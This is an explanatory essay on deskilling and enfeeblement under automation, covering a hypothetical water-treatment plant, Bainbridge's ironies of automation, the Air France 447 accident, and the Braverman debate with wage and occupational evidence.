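# Deskilling and enfeeblement: what happens to human skill when machines take over the work

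## What deskilling and enfeeblement mean

Deskilling is the loss of a particular skill by people who had it, or the removal of that skill from a job. Enfeeblement is a wider condition in which a group or a whole society loses the general ability to run, redirect or do without the machines it depends on. Either can happen when machines take over people's work. Researchers in medicine, labour studies and AI safety sometimes mean different things by these words.

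The worry about deskilling is much older than AI. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* dates it to the late nineteenth century, when factory machinery began to replace human labour on a large scale. Crowston and Bolici (2025), in *Deskilling and upskilling with AI systems*, trace the worry about computers to 1960, and think AI has revived it because AI can affect so many more kinds of work.

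### Two senses of each word

The older use of "deskilling" concerns jobs. The work left for people "requires a lower level of skill than the original job", as Crowston and Bolici put it. As an example, they describe a 2022 experiment by Campero and colleagues in which programmers rebuilt a web page in HTML, half of them with a language model that generated the code. Campero and colleagues then gave the same tool to 50 people who were not programmers, and 95% of them finished in about the time the professionals took. The programmers presumably knew as much HTML afterwards as before, but an employer would have to pay for less of that knowledge. This sense of the word therefore matters to the followers and critics of Harry Braverman, whose deskilling thesis *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (2026) discusses as a matter of employers' control over workers.

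In medicine, "deskilling" usually refers to a person's loss of skill. *Ontological deskilling* describes one family of accounts in which a machine takes over a task and the clinician's own skill deteriorates for lack of repetition and correction. The job's title and requirements may stay the same while the clinician gradually loses the ability to meet those requirements.

"Enfeeblement" has a similar split. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, use it for scenarios in which people become "physically or mentally weaker" because of help or interference from AI systems. This sense concerns individuals, and the measures they suggest tracking, such as attention span, numeracy and working memory, can be tested in each person.

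The computer scientist Stuart Russell meant something else by enfeeblement in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, the danger Russell describes is that people gradually lose the know-how that keeps their civilisation going, and end up like passengers on a ship that machines run. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, again ties the word to machines taking over the management of civilisation. A population could be fit, numerate and well read and still be enfeebled in this sense, if nobody in it could restart the power grid. Rousse adds a third meaning, the erosion of people's capacity to care about things and about each other, but that mostly concerns what makes life worth living. Russell's sense is the one that bears on whether people can still run their machines or manage without them.

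### A water plant

A hypothetical town draws its water from a river and cleans it at a treatment plant. River water carries fine silt that will not settle by itself, so the operators add a coagulant, a chemical that makes the particles clump and sink. Too little leaves the water cloudy and clogs the filters, while too much wastes money and can cause other problems. To find the dose, the operator on shift fills a row of beakers with river water, adds a little more coagulant to each than to the last, stirs them, lets them stand, and picks the smallest dose that gives clear water. After twenty years, she can look at the river after rain and guess the dose before the beakers settle.

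Then the company installs a controller. Sensors measure the river's flow, acidity and cloudiness, and software sets the pumps.

By the first morning, her job requires one less skill, and the company could advertise it to people who have never touched the beakers, though she still has the skill herself. If she then goes some years without running the test, her unaided performance (how well she does the task with the machine switched off) will probably have dropped, which means she has lost skill too. The company still counts her as the fallback, meaning the person or team who must take over when the machine fails or cannot handle a case.

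A job can stop requiring a skill without the worker losing it. An operator whose main job no longer involves dosing by hand keeps the skill if she works weekends at an older plant where workers still do it.

### From one operator to the whole trade

Suppose she does lose it. The town is hardly worse off, so long as somebody on each shift can still run the beakers.

Then her colleagues get rusty too, a couple of them retire, and their replacements never learn the test, until nobody at the plant can dose by hand. Crowston and Bolici describe a similar case at a real company, which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied in 2023. Its accountants relied on a heavily automated accounting package until they, and therefore the company, could no longer carry out one process without it. The problem became apparent when the company replaced the package with a less automated one.

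The plant may also have lost verification capacity, which is the ability of an organisation's people to detect a specified kind of error without their usual automated checker. If the error is too small a dose and the usual checker is the cloudiness sensor, the plant has this capacity if someone on shift would catch the error by drawing a sample and examining it. The error must be specified because the same staff may notice a failing pump very quickly but almost never notice a drifting dose.

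A plant in this state has a problem, but the water trade is not yet enfeebled. The manager can still get help from people who work elsewhere, by borrowing an operator from up the valley, calling out the manufacturer's technician, or sending staff back to college.

Now suppose those people are gone. Every plant in the country has bought nearly the same controller. The college dropped the beaker test from its course when employers stopped asking for it, and the lecturers who taught it have retired. The technicians who repair controllers follow a diagnostic program and cannot trace a fault that the program misses. The manuals survive, but their writers assumed that readers had already done the test under supervision. When a fault appears in the software that all the plants share, nobody can dose by hand, teach others to do it quickly, or repair the controller.

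Deskilling becomes enfeeblement when the loss spreads from the plant to the trade and reaches the people who could have restored the skill. The number of operators who have forgotten the test is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Thousands could forget, and the trade would recover fairly soon if it still had a few dozen good teachers and some competent repairers. Even if the trade could not recover, society would be enfeebled only with respect to water. It would be enfeebled in Russell's full sense if power, food, medicine and the rest were in the same condition.

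The general test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is whether people could take a task back in practice, whatever their formal right to do so. An organisation may have full legal authority over a system and physical access to its off switch, yet be unable to accept the consequences of using it because nothing else does the work. The water company owns its controllers and keeps the key to the cabinet, but that helps very little if switching them off turns the tap water brown by evening. The paper lists some things that make stopping less disruptive, including independent fallback systems, people who have kept their expertise, and changeover procedures that someone has tried.

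### Why many losses need not add up

People lose skills all the time without becoming helpless. Some skills simply stop being needed. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, borrow an example from Ke and colleagues: surgeons who trained after keyhole surgery became widespread never learned to operate without it, and do not need to. (The example is less clean than it looks, since surgeons sometimes have to abandon the keyhole approach partway through and open the patient up. The general point survives.)

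In other cases, new skills replace old ones. Crowston and Bolici cite Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 account of a paper mill where automation let production workers control more of the process than before. The water operators might likewise become good at calibrating sensors and spotting bad ones. If operators as a group can do that, and can repair and reprogram their controllers, they still control their machines even if none of them remembers how to use the beakers.

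How much a loss of skill matters also depends on what people still have to do. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) points out that people can delegate some functions with little harm but must remain able to perform others, because someone has to supervise the system, contest its output or recover from its failures. It calls a tolerable arrangement "governable dependence", which means that people can observe their dependence, it suits their role, and they keep the capacities the role still requires. By that standard, people in a trade could lose many skills without harm if their work no longer required them.

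*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) takes the opposite view, that enfeeblement grows out of many small decisions to delegate, each reasonable for the person who makes it. In its account, individual weakness then becomes the helplessness of a whole society as organisations automate hiring, lending and diagnosis, and past some threshold the process reinforces itself.

The water plant suggests when losses of skill are likely to add up. Each manager's emergency plan is to borrow an operator from the next plant, which is sound if only one plant relies on it. But if a hundred plants have the same plan, and all bought the same controller within a few years of each other, the reserve they are counting on does not exist, and no manager can see this from inside a single plant. So losses add up when they have a common cause and affect everyone at the same time, above all when they affect teaching and repair,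 the skills that people use to get other skills back. Scattered losses with unrelated causes mostly don't add up in this way. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, sensibly treat the deskilling of physicians and the fragility of a health system with single points of failure as separate perils, and enfeeblement requires something of both.

### Five related terms

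Skill decay is the measured decline of a learned skill over a period without practice. To show it at the plant, a trainer would have to score the operator's beaker test when the controller arrived and again after a known period without practice.

Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because a machine did the work a person would have learned it from. Tsim and colleagues suggest that it is harder to detect than a decline in skill, because a recruit who never learned the beaker test has no earlier score for comparison.

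Mis-skilling means learning wrong habits or judgements from a machine's errors. An operator who watches a badly tuned controller overdose for years may come to see the high dose as normal. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) stresses that people will trust an automated suggestion even against their own judgement.

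The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when someone who was not following a task takes it over slowly or wrongly. This can happen even if their skill is intact, because they have to work out what has been going on before they can do anything useful.

### One failed takeover, three causes

One night a storm turns the river brown. Silt coats the cloudiness sensor, so its reading stays low and the controller keeps adding far too little coagulant. By morning the filters have clogged and the town has no clean water. The operator on duty should have taken over but did not do so successfully. At least three different explanations fit these facts, though an inquiry could easily record only "operator error".

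Perhaps she switched to manual control promptly but ran the beaker tests badly and chose the wrong dose. In that case, her skill had faded, and regular shifts on manual control would have helped.

She could perhaps have run the beakers well. But the controller normally needs nothing from her, so she had spent three hours on paperwork, and when the filter alarm went off she had to work out how high the river was, what the dose had been and when the trouble had started. More practice with beakers would have helped her little. An earlier alarm might have helped, or a display that kept the trend in view, or duties that made her look at the river now and then.

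Or perhaps she saw brown water as she walked past the intake, went back to a screen that showed a normal reading, and decided that the screen must be right. Her mistake was trusting the instrument too much, not a lack of skill or attention. The company could fit a second sensor of a different type, show operators how often the first one has been wrong, and run drills in which a trainer feeds in a false reading.

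Three tests can help tell these causes apart. The first measures the operator's unaided performance by switching the controller off on a quiet afternoon, with plenty of warning, and scoring her beaker test. The second hands her control without warning in the middle of a shift, and any delay or error beyond what the first test showed points to the out-of-the-loop problem. The third leaves the controller running with a false reading to see whether she challenges it. Studies of deskilling often run only one of these tests, which reveals rather little about the other two causes. The causes also interact, since an operator who knows that her manual skill has declined has some reason to believe the screen.

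### Where the views divide

Four views dominate the debate. The first comes from the study of control rooms and holds that automation deprives human operators of the practice they need to take over when it fails. Its classic statement is Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Braverman's followers argue that employers remove skill from jobs to control the people doing them. Others reply that skill mostly moves to different tasks, as it did in the paper mill Zuboff studied. The fourth view, held by Russell and by Critch and Krueger, is that enfeeblement could eventually lead humanity to lose control of the machines. A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, a water company that removes skill from its jobs to save on wages will also deprive its workers of the practice they need as a backup.

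The disagreements come down to six questions that evidence can help answer. Which skills fade without use, and how fast? Does using AI erode the skills of already experienced professionals? Does it keep newcomers from becoming skilled? Can people who no longer do the work still check it? Will firms and markets keep enough human skill when it costs money every year but is needed only in an emergency? Can people maintain a skill that the machine has made unnecessary, or rebuild it after losing it?

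## The view that automation deprives its human backup of practice

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, studied the people who run industrial plants. Engineers often saw these operators as the unreliable part of a plant and hoped to remove them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that engineers who try this tend to end up relying on operators for harder work than before, while the automation takes away the practice that made the operators good at it.

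### What the designer leaves to the operator

A designer automates the tasks he knows how to specify and leaves the operator the ones that the designer "cannot think how to automate". These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them. The operator mostly watches the automatic system and, if it goes wrong, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

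Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill. Bainbridge gives the example of moving a process from one steady level to another, such as a higher temperature. An experienced operator gets it there smoothly with a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots the other way. The difference is largely in knowing how much to adjust and when, and this finer judgement fades most without use. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only watching may therefore have become an inexperienced one. She has to act, wait to see the effect and act again. If a reading then moves the wrong way, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or she has misjudged the adjustment.

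An operator also needs to know how the plant behaves to work out how to handle an unfamiliar fault. People recall most easily what they use often, and Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that her readers passed an exam in and have ignored since. People also develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Operators taught it in a classroom without suitable exercises will probably understand and remember little of it.

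Operators also need a running picture of the plant. Someone controlling a process keeps in mind conclusions drawn from the readings more than the readings themselves, for example that a tank will be full in twenty minutes and another valve should be opened soon. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and so runs into the out-of-the-loop problem.

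This matters more because takeovers are hard. The machine handles normal running, so people take over when something unusual is wrong, and the operator then "needs to be more rather than less skilled". A good controller can make things worse by hiding a fault as it grows. If a tank springs a slow leak, the controller pumps harder to hold the level, which looks normal until the pump reaches its limit and the operator has to take over. She cannot prevent this just by watching closely, because people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens.

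The psychologist James Reason restated the argument in his 1990 book *Human Error*. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* quotes the passage where he wrote that operators lose their skill "in precisely those activities that justify their marginalised existence". Operators are there to handle emergencies, but they would get practice at this only during emergencies.

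A more reliable controller therefore gives its operators less practice. Suppose a controller needs rescuing once a year and five crews share the shifts. Each crew then handles a real takeover about once every five years. If the controller becomes ten times as reliable, the interval grows to fifty years, longer than a career. In a plant with frequent alarms, by contrast, operators practise as part of their daily work. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators. That training is also hard to design, because nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of. She recommends teaching general strategies, and notes that it is odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence.

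### The operators who learned on the old plant

These effects can take a long time to appear. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, skills that later operators could not be expected to have. The water-plant operator who spent twenty years working with beakers has such skills. Her successor may have the same title, screen and emergency instructions, but has never chosen a dose.

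Macroresilience, a blog on finance and automation, argues that experts are often the keenest to automate parts of their own job, and that they supervise the result well because they can still sense when it is malfunctioning. A derivatives trader who spent years with simple pricing models can usually tell when a complex one has gone wrong, but a trader who has only used the complex one may not. If a company judges a new system by its first few years, it is therefore judging results that depend partly on experienced staff it will not be able to replace.

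By the time the weakness shows, going back to the old tools may be difficult. The new generation never used them, so the return would at first make matters worse. Investigators attribute the failures to human error, which looks like a reason to automate further.

In a comment on the Macroresilience post, the writer Steve Waldman suggested a way to give the human backup more practice. If one pilot looked after fifty drones, failures that were rare for each drone would be frequent for the pilot. The blog's author thought this might work for a pilot on call who answers distress signals, though less well for one who has to monitor every drone. The suggestion is good for manual skill, which depends on how often each person intervenes. But it also makes it harder for the pilot to keep track of each drone, so they would arrive at each emergency knowing very little about that flight.

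### Air France 447

On the evening of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. It crashed into the Atlantic, and searchers took almost two years to recover the flight recorders. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the last minutes almost second by second.

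The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. At 2:10 a.m., in cloud at 35,000 feet, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The computers began to receive conflicting airspeeds. The autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic control of engine thrust. The flight controls dropped into a backup mode without the usual protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

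Nothing else was wrong with the aircraft, which was in level flight with working engines. The crew had to recognise that they had lost only their speed readings, then hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings returned. BEA simulated the aircraft's behaviour without pilot inputs and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually to one side but its height would have changed little.

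The copilot who was flying took the controls, fought a roll by moving the stick almost from stop to stop, and pulled the nose up at the same time. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and slowed down. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, read out some of the messages on the screen, noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose, but not enough. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. He set maximum thrust and kept pulling the nose up.

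When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the trouble began, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still raised. None of the three men identified the stall, which pilots correct by lowering the nose. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died. The blocked probes had made the speed on the left-hand display wrong for 29 seconds, and on the right-hand one for at most 61.

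BEA calls the first stick movements "abrupt and excessive", and wrong for high altitude, where the normal angle of the wings is already close to the angle at which they stall. Neither copilot had been trained in flight to fly by hand at that height. They had practised stalls in the simulator at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew what was coming. The copilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months, but these hours had not made up for the missing training, because the autopilot does the flying in cruise and he had made only 16 landings.

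For high-altitude handling, that looks more like never-skilling than the case Bainbridge described, of an expert who has lost skill through lack of practice. An internal Air France review found that some long-haul pilots had poor piloting abilities, but it assessed their skill at only one time, so it cannot show whether they had once been better.

Surprise was also a major factor. Both copilots had practised handling unreliable airspeed in a simulator the previous winter, but they knew the scenario beforehand, and it did not include the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic. The BEA thinks the shock of the disconnection, made worse by the pilot's earlier worry about the weather, helps to explain why his first inputs were so violent. It has more difficulty explaining why he kept pulling up.

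The cockpit's design made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but they displayed no message saying so. The screen listed consequences instead, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The flight director, a pair of green bars that shows the pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times, and at times it indicated nose up. The stall warning was a voice and a chirping sound with no symbol of its own on the displays, and it competed with another alarm.

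When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system treated readings of the wing's angle as invalid and silenced the stall warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped. Even a well-practised pilot could have drawn the wrong conclusion from that.

A comparison with other crews helps to separate these causes. BEA studied 13 other cases in which Airbus A330s and A340s lost reliable speed readings in cruise, in one case for three minutes and twenty seconds. All 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and their altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet, apart from some deliberate descents. Yet BEA found no sign that any of the crews had applied the official procedure, and four crews had not identified the problem.

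Pilots often failed to diagnose the problem, usually without harm, because they kept the aircraft flying roughly as it had been. Flight 447 differed in how the pilot handled the aircraft in the first minute. Surprise and lack of skill both contributed to that, but the evidence doesn't show how much each did, since nobody had tested this pilot's hand flying at that height when he was calm and expecting it. The accident is strong evidence that a backup needs practice in the conditions where he will have to take over, but weaker evidence that automation had worn away a skill this pilot once had.

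### What remained unresolved in 2017

Barry Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, revisited Bainbridge's argument 34 years after she made it. His review, *Ironies of Automation*, uses her title and adds that the ironies are "still unresolved".

In one of his cases, an automatic controller hid a fault. A Boeing 747 on its way to San Francisco lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side, and the autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disconnected. The aircraft went into a spiralling dive, and the crew regained control seconds before it would have hit the water. The investigators thought the captain would probably have avoided the dive if he had taken over by hand as soon as the engine lost power, as pilots learn to do.

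Another case closely matches Bainbridge's prediction about inexperienced operators. Two senior officers on a cruise ship entered unsuitable settings into the automatic navigation system, the ship began to wander off course, and the officers then left the bridge. The second mate switched the system off and steered by hand, but each correction made the swings larger. The ship heeled 24 degrees, and 298 people were hurt. Strauch stresses that the mate did not know about the settings. His trouble therefore came at least partly from not understanding what was happening, and the case does not show that he had forgotten how to steer.

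Strauch points out, as Bainbridge did not, that automation can also conceal a weakness the operator already had. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two of his qualifying flight tests before passing them on second attempts. In service he usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches and controlled only the speed himself. This worked as long as he could see out of the window, but near Columbus, in cloud and snow, he let the speed fall until the aircraft stalled. His employer had little chance of noticing the weakness on ordinary flights, because the autopilot was doing the part he found difficult.

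Meanwhile, pilots' skill at running the automation had also become a problem. Designers kept adding functions, but airlines did not lengthen training to match. Strauch cites a 2013 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that pilots often "train themselves" to use the equipment on ordinary flights. Some airlines also did not want their pilots to do the manual practice that Bainbridge had recommended. The operator of a Boeing 777 that crashed at San Francisco in 2013 told its pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional flying by hand.

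These cases show that what Bainbridge described does happen, but not how often. Strauch picked accidents that illustrate Bainbridge's argument, and case studies seldom cover flights that a competent crew saved.

### The safety record

The obvious objection, which Strauch accepts, is that flying became much safer as automation spread. When Bainbridge wrote, two or three major airline accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When Strauch wrote, in 2017, the country's last fatal accident to a commercial jet had happened four years earlier, at San Francisco. Accidents had also become rarer at refineries and nuclear power stations. If automation left people unable to cope, one might expect accidents to have become more common.

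Automation is only part of the reason flying has become safer; Strauch also points to better procedures, training and oversight. Some of the most useful new equipment warns pilots about high ground or other aircraft but leaves the flying to them, so it doesn't reduce their practice. Still, machines that fly accurately for hours without getting tired have surely prevented many accidents, though these don't appear in the statistics.

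The reply is that Bainbridge's argument concerns the failures that remain. Suppose that well-practised operators of an old system face a hundred emergencies and mishandle five, causing five accidents. Automation then cuts the emergencies to ten, but the operators are out of practice and mishandle a quarter of them. Accidents fall to two and a half on average, so the system is twice as safe as it was. With their old skill, though, the operators would have mishandled only one emergency in twenty, causing half an accident on average. Loss of practice therefore accounts for most of the remaining accidents. In this example, the operators would have to mishandle more than half of the ten emergencies before automation did more harm than good.

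A falling accident rate therefore cannot refute Bainbridge, nor can a list of crashes show that automation was a mistake. Accident totals don't show how often people fail when they take over, or how often they would have failed with more practice, and one would need both figures to measure the harm from lost practice.

Bainbridge thought that some automated systems need no practised human backup. If stopping is simple and cheap, she would have the machine shut itself down. If a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response can help, and engineers should not build the plant if they cannot make that response reliable enough. Her argument applies most strongly to systems that cannot simply stop but that fail slowly enough for a person to act, such as an aircraft over the ocean.

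In those systems, the people who judge the risk often count on the human backup. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew before 2009 that ice could block the probes. According to the BEA, they considered the danger under control partly because a procedure for lost airspeed existed, although crews had repeatedly failed to apply it. Nobody had to test that assumption about the backup as long as no aircraft strayed far from its path.

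The good safety record of airlines may also be partly due to how pilots learn. As Strauch notes, they typically start on simple aircraft without automation and move up to complex ones, so even the youngest airline pilot has at some time flown by hand. In a trade where newcomers start on the automated system, workers lack that experience, so the airlines' record is a poor guide to how well they would take over from the automation.

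## The views that employers remove skill and that skill moves to other tasks

In Bainbridge's account, operators lose their skill largely by accident. Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), argued that employers often want to remove skill from their workers' jobs. His critics reply that when one task comes to require less skill, another usually comes to require more. Both sides mainly study the skill that jobs require, so they rely on wages, task lists and the histories of particular trades, and seldom have tests of what workers can do.

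### Planning and doing

Braverman worked as a coppersmith, a pipefitter and a steelworker before he became a socialist publisher. He kept finding a contradiction in what he read about work. Experts wrote that modern jobs demanded more and more education, but sometimes the same experts wrote that jobs now consisted of operations too petty to interest anyone.

In his explanation, an employer who hires a worker for a day buys the capacity to work for that day, but not a set amount of work. If only the machinist knows how long a part should take to make, his manager cannot tell whether the machinist is being careful or slow. So the manager has a reason to find out how the job is done, write it down and hand it back as instructions.

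Around 1900, the American engineer Frederick Taylor turned this into a system called "scientific management". *Labor, Capital, and Machine* describes how he broke jobs into small timed steps and told workers how to perform each one, down to the movements of their hands. His metal-cutting experiments lasted about 26 years and produced slide rules that gave the right speed for a cut, which machinists had until then judged from experience.

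Braverman called the result a separation of conception from execution. Planning moves to an office, and workers in the workshop carry out the plans. These workers need less training and cost less, and the employer can replace them more easily if they object. Braverman did not deny that some people gained skill. In a passage quoted in The Next Layer's review of *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, he described new occupations that handle the "paper replica of production". But he thought that engineers and managers gained the command over the work that everyone else lost.

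### Babbage's wage argument

Cheaper labour is the simpler of the two motives, and Braverman took his argument for it from the mathematician Charles Babbage. Adam Smith had explained that dividing pin-making into steps makes each worker faster. Babbage added, in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), that it also lets the employer buy exactly as much skill as each step requires.

Suppose a workshop gets eight orders a day, and each order takes one hour of difficult setup and seven hours of simple work. A craftsman who can do all of it earns $40 an hour, and a labourer who can do only the simple part earns $15. If eight craftsmen take one order each, the day's wages come to $2,560. If one craftsman does all the setup and seven labourers do the rest, the wages come to $1,160, although nobody works any faster.

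Babbage found that daily wages in the pin trade ranged from four and a half pence to six shillings. If the best-paid man had made the whole pin just as quickly, the labour would have cost about three and three-quarter times as much. Babbage thought the principle held for mental work too. His example was Gaspard de Prony, a French engineer who produced huge mathematical tables with a handful of mathematicians, a few people to turn their formulas into numbers, and sixty to eighty others, most of whom could only add and subtract.

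The workshop now has one skilled person where it used to have eight. She sets up machines for eight hours a day instead of one, so her skill has probably improved. But nobody can stand in for her, and the seven labourers are not learning to set up the machines.

Babbage's argument applies even to an employer who has no interest in controlling workers. Such an employer would keep skilled work wherever that was cheaper, while one who wanted control might pay extra to remove the need for skill. To tell these motives apart, it would help to find a case where managers could choose between a machine that used the workers' skill and one that bypassed it.

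### Noble's machine tools

The historian David Noble thought he had found one, and described it in *Forces of Production* (1984). To cut a metal part, a machinist reads the drawing, decides on the order of the cuts, and adjusts the speed by watching and listening. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate this work. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape, and the tape then guided the machine in making copies. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the path of the cutting tool from the drawing and wrote it as numbers, so nobody had to make the part by hand.

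Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed numerical control with money from the US Air Force, which then paid to install the machines in its contractors' factories. General Electric built record-playback machines that worked, but the method never caught on. Noble argued that numerical control prevailed because managers liked a system that took programming away from the shop floor and the Air Force was covering much of the cost, rather than because of technical merit. He also found that factories still needed good machinists, because programs contained mistakes, tools wore down and castings varied.

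The choice also had technical reasons. Numerical control could cut curved aircraft parts that a machinist would have struggled to make by hand, and a program is easier to correct than a recording. Noble makes a good case that another kind of automation was possible and that managers' wish for control counted against it. But numerical control is a single technology whose main customer was an air force, so it is hard to say how much that wish mattered.

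### Craftsmen's pay since the 1950s

If Braverman was right about the general direction, craft skill should have lost value in many places. Kunst (2020), in *Deskilling among Manufacturing Production Workers*, looked for this loss in wage records from 169 countries between 1953 and 2008 and employment records from 146 countries between 1960 and 2016. He compared craftsmen with other production workers (machine operators and labourers). To count as a craftsman in his data, a worker must understand the materials, the tools and every stage of production, which is close to what Braverman had in mind.

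In the 86 countries with data for the whole period, craftsmen earned roughly 37% more than other production workers in the 1950s and about 9% more by the 2000s. In 44 countries with suitable records, the average number of craftsmen for each other production worker also fell, from 4.9 around 1974 to 1.4 around 2009. A few countries with very high ratios raise those averages, but the median fell too, from 2.6 to 0.9. The fall in both relative pay and share of jobs suggests that employers wanted fewer craftsmen, since a growing supply of them would have lowered their pay but raised their share of jobs.

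Kunst explains this with a model in which a factory's output is

Q = (C + K)^(1−β) × O^β

where C is craft labour, K is machinery, O is other production labour, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Craft labour and machinery are added together because either can do the same work. A craftsman therefore cannot earn more than the machinery that would replace him costs, and his wage falls as machinery gets cheaper. Other production labour multiplies the total, so each of those workers becomes more productive when the factory buys more machines. By Kunst's estimate, the growth of machinery and other capital per worker accounts for a little over half of the fall in craftsmen's relative pay and employment.

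Kunst found little sign that machine operators gained what the craftsmen lost, though the model allows for this. The pay of operators and labourers did not clearly rise relative to that of manual and other non-office workers outside manufacturing, and the share of them who had finished secondary school grew no faster than among employees in general. White-collar staff, who had much more schooling, took over the new skilled tasks. In his 2019 column on the same research, Kunst concludes that Braverman and the economists who say technology favours skilled workers may both be right.

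Kunst's figures record the market value of skills. He could not follow individuals, so the figures do not show whether a displaced craftsman forgot his trade or kept practising it at weekends. They also do not show what managers wanted, since they fit both Babbage's account of employers cutting costs and Braverman's account of employers seeking control over workers.

### The case against Braverman

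The sociologist Kenneth Spenner thought Braverman's followers were looking at too few jobs. In *Deciphering Prometheus* (1983), he pointed out that the skill level of work can change because jobs change or because people move between them. A study of one factory can show only the first kind of change. If the factory simplifies its machinists' work while hospitals and laboratories hire thousands of people, work in the country as a whole may be getting more skilled. Spenner had earlier compared descriptions of several hundred American occupations in the 1965 and 1977 editions of a government dictionary of jobs, and found only a very slight overall increase in skill.

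Spenner also distinguished how complicated a job is from how much say the worker has over it. Braverman had treated the two as declining together, but a nurse with more equipment to master and more rules to obey has a more complicated job and less say over it.

Paul Attewell, another sociologist, objected in *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) that the evidence for deskilling relied heavily on case studies, and that the pursuit of profit doesn't always lead employers to simplify jobs. Skilled staff are often worth their wages because they can handle problems the routine doesn't cover. In *What Is Skill?* (1990), he discussed why skill is hard to measure. People who are good at something stop noticing how much skill it takes, and observers overlook it too. This makes it easy to underrate current jobs, such as clerical work, when comparing them with vanished crafts.

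Some of Braverman's fellow Marxists made a similar complaint about employers. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* reports Andrew Friedman's distinction between "direct control", which leaves workers very little discretion, and "responsible autonomy", in which managers give workers leeway because they want to use the workers' initiative. Employers who rely on responsible autonomy have a reason to let workers keep their skill. *Technological Change and the Division of Labor* (1989) found that new technology could raise or lower the skill of supermarket meatcutters, depending on the circumstances.

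Critics also accused Braverman of romanticising the old crafts. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that he had answered this in his introduction. He hoped for a future in which workers would command modern science and engineering as craftsmen once commanded their trades. That seems a fair answer to the charge of nostalgia, but it does not help much with Spenner's point, because a theory about work in general needs equally general evidence.

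### Which part of the job the machine takes

*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) provides evidence of that kind and a reason why automation affects jobs so differently. In the paper's model, a job is a bundle of tasks ranked by difficulty. A worker with expertise e can do any task whose difficulty t is no greater than e, and must be able to do every task in the job that machines have not taken over. The hardest task left for people therefore determines who is qualified for the job.

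Inventory clerks used to track stock and work out prices, which required some training. Software and handheld scanners took over much of that work and left clerks with the counting and shelving. Many more people could then do the job, and their arrival held wages down. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of stock and inventory clerks in the United States rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

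Computers took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the harder work, such as finding out why two sets of figures don't match. Clerks who could do that work became more productive and better paid, and there were fewer jobs for those who had mainly done the easier tasks. The number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million over the same period, and their hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17.

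The fall in the number of accounting clerks is harder to explain, since removing the easy tasks does not make the hard ones any harder. Autor and Thompson attribute it to a shortage of qualified people. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that each clerk now gets through so much work that employers need fewer of them. If the second explanation is right, some of the people who left could do the difficult work.

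To see whether the pattern was general, the two economists compared the tasks of 303 American occupations in 1977 and 2018. They scored each task by the words in its description, counting a word as expert if it is rare and tends to belong to one field, as "conduit" does. A rise of one standard deviation in a job's expertise was associated with an 18% rise in pay. A rise one-tenth as large was associated with about 5% fewer jobs per decade, relative to other occupations with a similar change in their number of tasks.

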